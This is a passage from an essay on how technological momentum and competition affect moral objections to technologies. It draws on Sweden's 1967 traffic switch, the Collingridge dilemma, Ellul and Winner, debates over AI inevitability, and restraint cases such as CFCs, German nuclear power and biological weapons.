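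In a consultative referendum in 1955, about 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left. In 1963 Parliament nevertheless approved a switch to the right and allowed four years to prepare. A special commission ran a large publicity campaign, and local authorities had to rebuild junctions and move or replace some 360,000 signs. Bus companies bought about 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and altered thousands of old ones. Several cities gave up their trams instead of converting them.

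In the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967, the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads. At 4:50, the remaining vehicles stopped, moved to the right and waited until 5:00 to continue. The change cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly 80 kronor per person in Sweden. Accidents fell at first, probably because drivers were nervous and speed limits were lower, then returned to their earlier level within a few years.

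From the next morning, the same lock-in that had kept drivers on the left kept them on the right. Once everyone else had switched, even a driver who disliked the change was safer following it, so the government did not have to persuade the 83% that they had been wrong.

Most technologies would be harder to change than the side of the road Swedes drove on. Swedes could travel just as well on the right, and nearly all their cars already suited it. Few people earned a living from left-hand traffic, whereas coal miners and plant owners would lose income if everyone switched to another fuel on the same day. Sweden's trams are a better guide to these harder changes. Their tracks, platforms and doors suited driving on the left, and officials in several cities thought the trams weren't worth the cost of converting them.

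### Physical and institutional causes

Field data can separate physical from institutional causes when one changes and the other does not. For example, Consumers Energy planned to close its J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025, 15 years before the end of the plant's design life. About a week before that date, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open, citing a risk of power shortages, and it renewed the order in August. The government's order can explain why the plant kept running that summer, but sunk costs cannot, because the equipment had not changed and the company had already decided to close the plant.

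The cause of persistence is usually harder to identify. Gui and Dai cite reports that American utilities have postponed plant closures to meet demand from data centres. The utilities may be responding to higher prices, a regulator's concern about blackouts or the low cost of running plants they have already paid for, and all of these can change in the same year. Lin and Rauch find the same difficulty in research on cities, where researchers struggle, even in the cleverest studies, to separate the effect of old roads and buildings from the attraction of other people and firms.

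Researchers can separate persistence from growth more easily, by counting new plants separately from old ones or comparing a town's later growth with that of similar towns. But these measurements contain almost no information about moral objections. Nobody was trying to abolish Richmond, one of the cities in the portage study, and Hiroshima's population figures don't show whether anyone thought rebuilding it was wrong. The 1955 referendum recorded how many Swedes opposed the change, but not their reasons. The estimate of 658 billion tonnes doesn't take into account whether people living near coal plants objected to them.

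## Whether momentum weakens ethical criticism

In the power-plant example, an objection worth £50 million was enough to stop construction but not to close the finished plant, although the smoke would harm the neighbours equally in both cases. Once the plant was built, acting on their objection was more expensive, but the objection was just as true. Large technological systems can also withstand moral criticism by giving the people who judge them a reason to protect them, by changing the standards those people use, or by leading critics to believe that objecting is pointless. Each of these effects needs a different reply.

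### The cost of acting on an objection

The Collingridge dilemma comes from British technology policy scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that by the time people know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, control "has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument, including his proposed responses to it.

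Collingridge had little faith in forecasting. He wanted people to choose technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and fix cheaply. He advised them to keep several options open, prefer designs with low fixed costs, and build many small units instead of a few large ones. In studies of nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, he treated long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

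Suppose a region needs 1,000 megawatts of electricity and is considering a new kind of plant. One large plant would cost £1,000 million, while ten small ones would cost £120 million each, or £1,200 million in total. Nobody will know whether the design is dangerous until a plant has run for a year, and if it is, the region will close everything it has built. A planner who starts with two small plants will lose £240 million instead of £1,000 million if the design is dangerous, but will eventually spend an extra £200 million if it is safe. Starting small is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of danger is more than about 21%, though the threshold would be higher if the region badly needed the power sooner.

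Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" that makes large systems look cheaper than they are. Electricity planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast high demand and build enough capacity to meet it. Customers get used to plentiful power and use more of it, so the forecast comes true. A planner who proposes saving energy instead then seems reckless.

Collingridge's remedy doesn't help with every technology. Nobody can recall a long-lived chemical after it has spread through rivers and soil, even if the factories that made it were small. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over more powerful interests.

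Control doesn't always decline as knowledge grows. Officials may learn late that a food dye is harmful and still get manufacturers to replace it within months. *Social Control of Technological Risks* therefore considers knowledge and control separately. It finds that risks have been harder to manage when their causes are newly identified, when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. The dilemma applies mainly to objections that depend on evidence about consequences. Someone who thinks it is cruel to keep hens in cages too small to turn round in can object before the first such farm opens.

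Defenders of an established system can fairly reply that the harm caused by changing it also matters morally. Closing a power station, for example, might leave hospital patients without electricity. That is a reason not to close the plant immediately, but the owner could still fit filters, compensate the neighbours or set a closing date. It also matters how the system became hard to change. A builder who knowingly puts half a house on someone else's land has a weak claim to keep it just because demolition would be expensive. The nuclear executive who wanted steel and concrete in the ground before opponents noticed was planning to make much the same claim.

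### Judges with something to lose

A large system employs many of the people who understand it best. An engineer who knows enough to judge a reactor has probably trained for years to work on reactors, and if she concludes that nobody should build them, she will need another career. Even if she is honest, she may find the arguments for reactors a little more convincing than an outsider would.

According to Collingridge, such biases can go unnoticed when some interests can afford far more expert help than others, when a few experts dominate a field, or when secrecy rules protect important facts from criticism. Genus and Stirling give the example of Robert Kehoe, the leading scientific authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Kehoe was also medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive used in petrol.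 In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who became interested in lead while measuring the age of the Earth, argued that people were carrying far more of it than was natural. American regulators began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s.

Kehoe's stake in lead did not by itself show that he was wrong, and critics can have one too. Thomas Edison warned the public about the dangers of alternating current while selling direct current. Collingridge therefore saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates, provided everyone expected them to disagree. The lead case supports him, because it took someone from outside the field to challenge its leading authority. It also shows how long a mistake can last when few people can check it.

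### Standards that change with the technology

Someone who has nothing to gain from a technology may still judge it by standards that the technology helped to create. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a sweeping version of this argument in *La Technique* (1954), published in English as *The Technological Society*. His subject, technique, was wider than machines. The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018) quotes James Fowler, who explains technique as a reliance on procedures that organise everything for the greatest efficiency. Ellul claimed that technique had become autonomous, meaning that its own requirements now determined how it developed.

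Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, stresses that in Ellul's account people still want things, think and make decisions at every step. But as methods become more effective, people stop discussing what the methods are for. Everyone favours happiness and justice, but hardly anyone asks what they require, and the practical question becomes which method works best. People can answer that question by measuring, so in Ellul's words a person "can decide only in favor of the technique that gives the maximum efficiency". On this view, a resident who says that a new road will spoil a valley is unlikely to persuade officials who are comparing journey times.

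Ellul thought that using any one technique responsibly would achieve little. According to *Ellul and Technique*, he believed that society needed a complete change in its habits or values. *The New Atlantis* (2015) recounts two early responses to his argument. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of radar, joked that Ellul was gloomy because he had grown up on "a diet of printed paper". Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, thought the idea of technique was too broad.

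Piel's criticism is more serious. If technique includes every efficient method, a well-run campaign to ban a pesticide also counts as technique, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence against Ellul. Efficiency also doesn't settle every choice. A railway engineer could try to carry the most passengers per hour, per pound spent or per tonne of fuel, and might design a different line for each. Someone has to decide which matters most. People don't always choose the more efficient system, either. London's local authorities kept their small power stations for years although many engineers wanted larger ones.

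Winner, an American political theorist, made a more limited claim. He defined reverse adaptation as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the multiple-choice test, which schools use because a computer can mark it quickly. Such a test can't measure how well a student writes, so teachers have less reason to teach writing, and students spend much of their final year practising for the test. The school chose the test to check its progress in educating students, but now it aims for high scores.

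Winner thought large organisations also do this deliberately. After the Moon landings, NASA had achieved its main goal but still had thousands of skilled staff. It proposed a space shuttle, trips to other planets and colonies on asteroids, and Winner thought the underlying argument was always that the country should not break up the team. He also described organisations that control their markets, influence their regulators, stimulate demand or publicise a crisis. In the 1970s, American power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy shortage.

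Winner did not claim that all large systems behave this way, or that it is always wrong when they do. He suggested measuring how much government and consumer spending followed the pattern, but did not do so himself. NASA is a mixed example. It wanted a new purpose and got its shuttle, but by the early 1970s Congress had cut its budget to less than half of its 1960s peak in real terms.

These changes affect criticism because defenders of a technology often treat progress as the standard everyone else has to meet. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, retells Winner's account of a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed. It made harvesting cheaper for large farms, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A group representing farm workers sued the university for spending tax money on a machine that benefited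 a few private interests. Many people dismissed the machine's opponents as being against technology or progress, and so avoided the question of who should have paid for the change.

Changing a moral standard because of a technology isn't always a mistake. In 2007 the Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip catalogued recurring arguments in debates about new technologies, including two opposing ones on this point. Supporters predict that people will get used to a technology and stop objecting, as most did with contraceptives and in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Opponents warn that getting used to it is how people become corrupted. Dutch law banned the creation of embryos for research but left room for views to change by requiring a review of the ban after five years.

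It matters why people change their minds. Many people came to accept IVF partly because the children were healthy, which answered one of their worries. But if office workers accepted constant filming only because the younger ones had never worked without cameras, they would have learned nothing that answers the original objection, so their acceptance would be poor evidence that the objection was mistaken. A new technology can also strengthen criticism of established ones. Swierstra and Rip also found that people can turn a new objection against an old practice. For example, if cloning farm animals is wrong because it treats living things as products, then perhaps ordinary factory farming is wrong too.

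### The argument from inevitability

Some people accept that an objection is correct and still think it is pointless to act on it. Their argument usually has three steps:

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. So it will make no difference if we refuse to build it.
3. So we have no duty to refuse.

The first step is hard to assess until someone says who will build what, and by when. It may be almost certain that some country will build a given weapon within fifty years, but much less certain that a particular company will build it by 2030. Directors deciding whether the company will do so cannot treat their own decision as a fact about the future. The historian Alex Roland compares a technology to an open door. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) explains that people in this comparison choose twice, first when they open the door by inventing something and again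 when they decide whether to go through it.

The first step can also be true of each member of a group but false of the group as a whole. Suppose five companies can build a product, and each says truthfully that the other four will go ahead whatever it does. No single company can prevent the product by refusing, but all five could prevent it by agreeing to stop. The argument may then excuse a company for not refusing alone, but not for rejecting an enforceable agreement with the others. Rival governments face the same problem, except that no higher authority can enforce their agreement.

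Refusing to develop a technology may delay it, even if it is certain to arrive. Suppose a new pesticide will poison 1,000 farm workers a year until a safer product replaces it in ten years. If one company refuses to make it, a rival will start selling it two years later, so the refusal will spare 2,000 workers. Researchers may also use those two years to find an antidote or to finish the safer product sooner. The same reasoning counts against delay if the technology is beneficial. If a vaccine that saves 1,000 lives a year were delayed by two years, 2,000 more people would die.

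The third step doesn't follow from the second, since people can be responsible for taking part in a wrong they could not have prevented. A getaway driver can't excuse himself by saying the robbers had another driver available. More generally, a prediction that something will happen is not a reason to approve of it. The police can be certain that there will be burglaries next year, but that doesn't justify burglary.

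The argument is strongest when refusing would make things worse. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Anyone who cares only about results would say that George should take the job. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for his own actions. Still, it would be harsh to blame George for accepting, especially if he works slowly.

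The argument is fairly strong in cases like this one, where a replacement is ready, will do the same work or worse, and will not change course because someone else refuses. Nobody has a duty to prevent what they cannot prevent. A campaigner with little time may also do more good by pressing for safety rules than by demanding a ban that has no chance of passing. Inevitability is then a good reason to change tactics, although she can still say that the technology ought not to exist.

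Companies often want to conclude that they ought to build a dangerous technology because they will be more careful than their rivals. Whether this is right depends on whether they would build it instead of a rival or in addition to one. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one has a 3% chance. If only one of them can build the technology, society is safer if the careful company does. If both will build it, and their risks are independent, the total risk is about 4%, compared with 3% if the careful company had stayed out. The careful company could still be right to build it if its example or research made the rival safer, but it would need to reduce the rival's risk by about a third to bring the total back to 3%.

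### Inevitability in public debate

Swierstra and Rip found that supporters of a new technology often tell outsiders that it cannot be stopped, but discuss among themselves how to avoid trouble. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told the US Congress that public enthusiasm for new technologies tends to turn into disgust. She said that supporters of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of a few atoms, could prevent this by learning from the mistakes of biotechnology. Her advice would have been useless if the outcome had already been settled.

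People also argue both that nobody can stop a technology and that nobody should want to. In 2004 Philip Bond, a US official, said that it would be unethical to try to halt progress in nanotechnology, given what it could do for the poor and the sick. An opponent answering both arguments at once may not notice that the two claims need different evidence.

Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, accuses nanotechnology's supporters of contradicting themselves when it suits them. They called the technology revolutionary when promising benefits and nothing special when discussing its dangers. As the title suggests, they also presented it as both inevitable and precarious. Swierstra and Rip found a similar shift on novelty and explained it as a response to critics. Supporters first call a technology revolutionary to attract money, and when this alarms people,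 they reply that it is much like what came before.

Leach found the same tension in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Yet industry witnesses also warned that heavy regulation could hold the technology back, which Leach considers a contradiction.

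The two claims could both be true if they are about different places. AI might be certain to advance somewhere in the world even if strict American rules slowed it in the United States. But a witness who means this is making a claim about competition between countries, and should have to show that other countries would take over the work. Dally's remark was about algorithms that researchers had already published and nobody could withdraw, so it doesn't show that a company must pay for larger models.

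Leach's reading of the hearings is sometimes too strong. She treats inevitability as an assumption behind the testimony of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, although she accepts that he never stated it. At the same hearing, Altman proposed a government agency to license the most capable systems, which would make little sense if he believed nobody could control them. Blumenthal's remark may simply have been a realistic forecast of what Congress would do. Leach also interpreted the passages alone, so another reader might have sorted them differently. Her list of witnesses is better evidence of who got to speak. She counts ten industry representatives but gives the total number of witnesses as 16 in one place and 21 in another.

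Other studies have found similar language outside Congress. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines a 2024 essay in which Altman describes thousands of years of "compounding" discovery leading to AI. It concludes that the wording makes progress seem inevitable and helps justify very large investments. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds that critics of AI can be fatalistic too. People worried about human extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and some academic critics all describe its future as more or less settled, so they consider fewer ways of governing it. Swierstra and Rip had noticed this in the nanotechnology debate, where both supporters and opponents spoke of technology as an outside force that arrives in society on its own.

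These studies are good evidence that people use inevitability claims to support quite different policies, but much weaker evidence that the claims persuade anyone. Leach analysed what senators and witnesses said, and did not test whether Blumenthal would have supported a pause if nobody had used the metaphor of the genie and the bottle.

### Beliefs that bring about their object

If inevitability claims do persuade people, they may help bring about what they predict. Jedlička compares expectations about AI to a bank run, the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The expected improvement in missile accuracy came about in much the same way.

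The same thing can happen to a law. Suppose a bill to restrict a technology needs 51 of 100 votes. Twenty legislators will vote for it whatever happens. Another 40 agree with it, but will not anger a powerful industry for a bill they expect to fail. The bill gets 60 votes if everyone expects it to pass but only 20 if everyone expects it to fail, even though the legislators' moral views are the same in both cases. After a defeat, a lobbyist could say the vote had proved the technology unstoppable, when a majority had wanted to restrict it.

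This kind of belief has limits. Confidence alone will not make a machine work, and a bank with enough cash can survive a run. Telling people they are powerless can also make them angry enough to organise, and Jedlička expects this sort of resistance to influence the future of AI. His argument is theoretical, so it does not show which response is more common. But anyone who publicly declares a technology inevitable can influence whether it arrives, even without meaning to, so they should need better evidence than a weather forecaster, whose predictions do not affect the weather.

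### Refuted, outweighed or delayed

Momentum does not refute a moral objection. Whether a factory poisons its neighbours does not depend on how many people it employs. Experience with a technology can, however, refute an objection that depended on a prediction. Some people once feared that passing trains would frighten cows and sour their milk, and they were wrong because the milk stayed fresh, not because the railways had become too large to remove.

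However, momentum can create reasons to continue that outweigh a sound objection. If closing a plant would do more harm than its smoke does, its owner may be right to keep it open for now. The neighbours still have a claim to compensation and cleaner equipment. The same objection may still be a strong enough reason not to build a second plant, as in the economic model.

In most of the cases here, momentum delays action on an objection. Experts protect their field, people get used to a harm, or legislators wait for a majority that already exists. The objection to leaded petrol eventually succeeded, but too late for the people lead had already poisoned. When a harm is permanent, a long enough delay has the same result as rejecting the objection. Collingridge's advice to choose technologies that people can correct is most valuable in such cases, but people have to follow it before they build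 the system.

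## Technologies that were stopped, slowed or replaced

Leaded petrol eventually disappeared, but one success is poor evidence of how often people can stop a technology backed by money, factories and experts. Hughes's cases cannot show this either, because he chose systems that grew. A few researchers have instead collected examples of technologies that people delayed, gave up or never built.

### Collections of abandoned technologies

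Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a list of what he calls paths untaken. By his count it has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more research. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing, or at least deploying, a technology. A pause of a few weeks would not meet this definition, though Maas also collects cases of delay.

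Many of Maas's examples are weapons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Governments have pursued or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear-weapons programmes and, according to Maas, abandoned most of them.

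Other entries are delays that nobody chose. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also lists the early electric car, which he says lost out partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as likely a reason. The 160 entries are therefore possible cases to investigate, and the number of deliberate refusals must be smaller.

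Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is. An unbuilt weapon leaves few records, and anyone who finds them may assume the weapon would never have worked. This is plausible, but there is also a bias in the other direction, because promoters exaggerate what their projects can do and their claims are never tested if the project is cancelled. Teller's bomb is a good example of restraint only if somebody could have built it and had a use for it.

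AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harm to others. A company that drops a drug would pass the test if it did so to protect strangers who could never sue, but not if it did so for fear of lawsuits. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work, then picked promising ones to study in detail.

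AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power in some countries, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit global warming). It also lists ozone-depleting chemicals, human genetic engineering and biological weapons as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

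AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mainly concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have nevertheless blocked even small experiments, partly by arguing that the method hasn't been shown to be safe, which is hard to show without experiments. The norm against this research depended heavily on a few people. After one prominent figure in climate science broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

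Restraint can also reinforce itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost roughly in half, but if opponents stopped construction after one, a plant would still cost 80% as much as at the start. Investors would then have less reason to build, so the industry would gain even less of the experience that lowers costs.

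AI Impacts is least sure whether those who held back had a strong incentive to go ahead. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by finishing their Covid vaccines two months sooner. If a company had little to gain, its restraint is weak evidence that norms can overcome a strong incentive.

### Five cases side by side

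The table compares five technologies that governments restrained. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays and damaged the ozone layer. Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the child can pass on.

| | CFCs | American supersonic airliner | German nuclear power | Heritable genome editing | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
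| Money and plant committed | Very large, mostly users' equipment | About $1 billion and two unfinished prototypes | Very large, with 17 reactors in early 2011 | Small | Large state laboratories and factories |
| Substitutes | Ready for sprays, unready for much cooling | Ordinary jets | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Embryo testing for most couples | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
| Producers | A few chemical firms | One in America, two projects abroad | Four utilities | Potentially many clinics | A few large state programmes |
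| Visibility of harm | Low until the ozone hole | Very high (noise) | Low, except in accidents | Low, perhaps for years | Low, because of secrecy |
| Military value | Little | Little | Little | Little | Disputed |
| Who decided | Governments, by treaty | Congress | Government and parliament | National lawmakers and regulators | An American president, then governments by treaty |
| Did it last? | Yes, with some illegal production | Yes, so far | Yes, so far | Mostly, with one known breach | No, in the Soviet Union |

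Sunk costs did not decide these outcomes. CFCs and German nuclear power both ended, even though they had the most equipment in use. Genome editing had almost no industry behind it, but the restraint on it has already been breached once.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, when manufacturers already had cheap alternatives. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder, and the American equipment that relied on CFCs was worth more than $100 billion by an industry estimate. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when it no longer expected strict regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

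Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of new CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. The treaty restricted production and trade but let people keep using the refrigerators they owned, so owners lost little of what they had already spent. It also gave chemical firms a reason to develop substitutes. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined.

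Germany stopped building nuclear reactors long before it stopped running them. Protesters occupied a reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and the utility never built the plant. The last new West German reactor started up in 1989. A fast breeder reactor at Kalkar cost about 7 billion marks to build but never ran. In 2000 a government that included the Greens agreed with the utilities to close each remaining reactor after about 32 years of operation.

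Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 nuclear reactors in 2010, by 12 years on average. The Fukushima accident followed in March 2011, and within months parliament voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Eight never restarted, and the last three closed in April 2023 after a short extension during a gas shortage. The state paid the utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. This is stronger evidence against lock-in than the CFC case, because the government closed working plants with years of useful life left.

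Each new payment for the American supersonic airliner still needed approval. The government had agreed to cover 75% of the cost of developing the aircraft, a rival to the Anglo-French Concorde, and Boeing won the contract. To test public reaction to sonic booms, officials produced 1,253 of them over Oklahoma City in 1964. They expected the city to tolerate the booms because it depended on aviation, and its chamber of commerce held a dinner to celebrate being chosen, but complaints of damage ended the tests early. Airlines doubted that the aircraft would be profitable. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding.

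In May the House of Representatives tried to revive the project. By then Boeing had begun dispersing the team, and its chairman said restarting would cost at least another $500 million. The Senate refused again. Hughes counted skilled staff as part of a system's mass, and this project began losing its staff within weeks of losing its funding. Other countries did build supersonic airliners, as supporters had argued they would, but America lost little by staying out. Concorde's makers held 74 options from 16 airlines at its first flight, and only the British and French state airlines took theirs up.

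Genome editing and biological weapons show how much enforcement depends on detecting breaches. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos that became twin girls, and a third child was born later. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Outsiders learned of the births because he wanted recognition, but someone who wanted only a healthy child could have kept the editing secret.

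President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans development and production, took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

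Both the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs, and the Biological Weapons Convention were violated, but other countries could reliably detect only the CFC violations. CFCs mix into the air, and instruments far away can measure them. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after about 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions fell again by 2019. An anthrax laboratory, by contrast, can look like a vaccine laboratory from outside.

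### How mature systems decline

Some large systems ended without a government planning it. Sovacool and colleagues add three phases to Hughes's scheme to cover other ways a mature system can change. In reconfiguration, managers adapt the system and keep control of it, for instance by linking it to a neighbouring network or dropping unprofitable customers. In contestation, others challenge that control, either gradually or in a crisis. After a broken rail caused a fatal crash at Hatfield in 2000, for example, inspectors found about 3,400 sites with cracked rails, and the British railway was extensively restructured, both financially and institutionally. In decline, the system loses users, quality or territory. The phases can overlap, and a system may move back and forth between reconfiguration and contestation without ever declining.

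British coal went through all three. The system included mines, railways, power stations, factories and millions of domestic fireplaces, and at its peak around 1920 the mines employed more than a million people. It was already shrinking by the 1930s. Shortages and rationing in the early 1950s made coal look unreliable, and in December 1952 a smog in London killed thousands of people. Parliament passed Clean Air Acts, local authorities created smokeless zones, and the public came to see coal as dirty and old-fashioned. The government began to plan for four fuels instead of relying so heavily on coal, and encouraged households to heat their homes with gas.

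Cheap oil from the Middle East drew away more of British coal's customers. After 1979 Margaret Thatcher's government treated the miners as a monopoly that obstructed the market. It then privatised the electricity industry, whose new owners built gas-fired stations that displaced about 50 million tonnes of coal. Sovacool and colleagues report that coal output fell from 44 million tonnes in 1995 to 9 million in 2015.

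The moral objection to smoke had the most effect where people could act on it most easily. A family could change its heating within a few years and have a cleaner home. But British power stations burned more coal after the London smog of 1952 than before it, and the last coal-fired station closed 72 years later. Thatcher's conflict with the miners had nothing to do with smoke, but it probably did as much to shrink the coal industry as the Clean Air Acts did.

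American streetcars declined much faster, with hardly any moral objection. In 1914 they provided all the public transport in American cities. By 1937 only 4% of cities with public transport still relied on streetcars alone, and half used only buses, which were faster and could let passengers off at the kerb. In 1929 people in Burlington, Vermont, burned their last streetcar and celebrated. Streetcar companies had tracks, staff and customers in nearly every town of more than 10,000 people, but passengers preferred buses and switched to them.

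Sovacool and colleagues conclude that established systems rarely decline completely. This is an informed impression, because they chose their cases to illustrate the phases and did not count how many systems reached each one. The conclusion also depends on what counts as the system, since the streetcar companies largely disappeared while urban public transport survived.

### Competition between rivals

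In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered a different explanation for why some technologies are so hard to refuse. He argued that economic and military competition selects technologies that give their users an advantage, whatever most people would prefer. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he used the old comparison of technology to an open door and said that competition "forces us through".

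When a new technology appears, most groups can ignore it until one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger. The others must then copy that group or lose resources to it, even if nobody wants the final result. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, after which the typical person's health and welfare probably fell. But farming can feed many more people from the same land, so farmers could outnumber and displace neighbours who lived better.

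Selection can spread a technology even if no firm changes its mind about using it. If firms that use a new technology start with 1% of the market and grow by 10% a year, while firms that refuse it grow by 2%, the users will have half the market after about 61 years. If the users grew by only 3% a year, it would take about 470 years. Real firms copy each other, which speeds up the spread, but the size of the advantage still matters a great deal, so a society can refuse a slightly useful technology for a very long time.

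Dafoe's argument is compatible with the social construction of technology at a smaller scale. Cyclists and manufacturers may have been free to decide the shape of the bicycle, while competition ensured that transport in general became faster. He thinks historians who study individual decisions closely tend to miss such long-term trends.

The competitive pressure Dafoe describes comes from rivals outside a system, unlike momentum, which builds from commitments within it. A country with no reactors, engineers or customers has no nuclear momentum, but it may still want a bomb if its neighbour has one. Competition can also destroy a system with strong momentum, as it did the streetcars. Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated. The two explanations also call for different remedies. Compensation may persuade the owner of an old plant to close it, but a government that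 fears a rival's weapons needs some assurance that the rival will disarm too.

Tokugawa Japan, which Maas includes in his survey, fits Dafoe's explanation fairly well. Its rulers restricted firearms for about 250 years, although historians dispute how strictly. Japan had made many guns before the restrictions, so it had skills and workshops to protect. It also had few foreign enemies who could reach it. It rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

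Like Hughes's theory, this one becomes circular unless historians estimate a technology's advantage before they know whether it spread. The British and French governments estimated Concorde's advantage in advance and were badly wrong, which suggests that fear of falling behind can push countries into technologies that bring them no advantage.

### The part the moral objection played

Moral objection alone did not stop any of the five technologies. With CFCs, self-interest strongly supported the objection, because thinner ozone means more skin cancer in the countries that make the chemicals. American officials calculated that the treaty's benefits to the United States would far exceed its costs. DuPont could also hope to sell the replacements. The case might therefore fail AI Impacts' test, which requires someone to give up a gain for the sake of others. The scientists' warning was still essential,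 because without it nobody would have looked for a substitute for a cheap, safe refrigerant.

The Senate vote against funding the supersonic airliner was so close that several arguments may each have been necessary. If three senators had switched sides, the funding would have survived by 49 votes to 48. An argument about noise was therefore decisive if it won over three senators, and so was an argument about cost if it won over another three. Britain and France heard similar complaints about noise and built Concorde anyway, so the objection was not enough to stop governments that were determined to pay for the aircraft.

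Germany is the best evidence among the five cases that moral criticism can defeat an established system, because the objection there overcame a working industry. It succeeded partly because utilities had not started a new plant for decades and other sources could supply the power, and the Fukushima accident set the timing. France kept its reactors after the same accident, but Germany had a large protest movement, a party that had grown partly out of it, and an earlier agreement to close the plants. The accident was effective in Germany because opponents had spent more than thirty years preparing for such a moment.

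The success of nuclear power's opponents does not show that they were right. AI Impacts estimates that rejecting nuclear power can cause thousands of deaths a year in a country, mainly through pollution from the fuels used instead.

Genome editing is the closest case to a technology restrained by moral concerns alone. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none expressly allowed it. But the incentive to edit embryos has been modest, because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can test their embryos instead, and editing is not yet safe. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether editing could be made safe. If the work succeeds, lawmakers will have to decide whether worries about inequality and consent are enough to justify prohibition without the safety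 objection.

Biological weapons had long caused revulsion, and governments agreed in 1925 not to use them in war. Nixon's decision to renounce them also followed public alarm over chemical weapons, after a nerve-gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968. His advisers, however, thought germ weapons were slow and unreliable, and feared that poorer countries could copy them cheaply. Because the United States had nuclear weapons, it gave up little by renouncing biological ones. Soviet leaders also had nuclear weapons but came to the opposite conclusion, so a substitute and a shared norm did not guarantee restraint.

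### Limits of small samples

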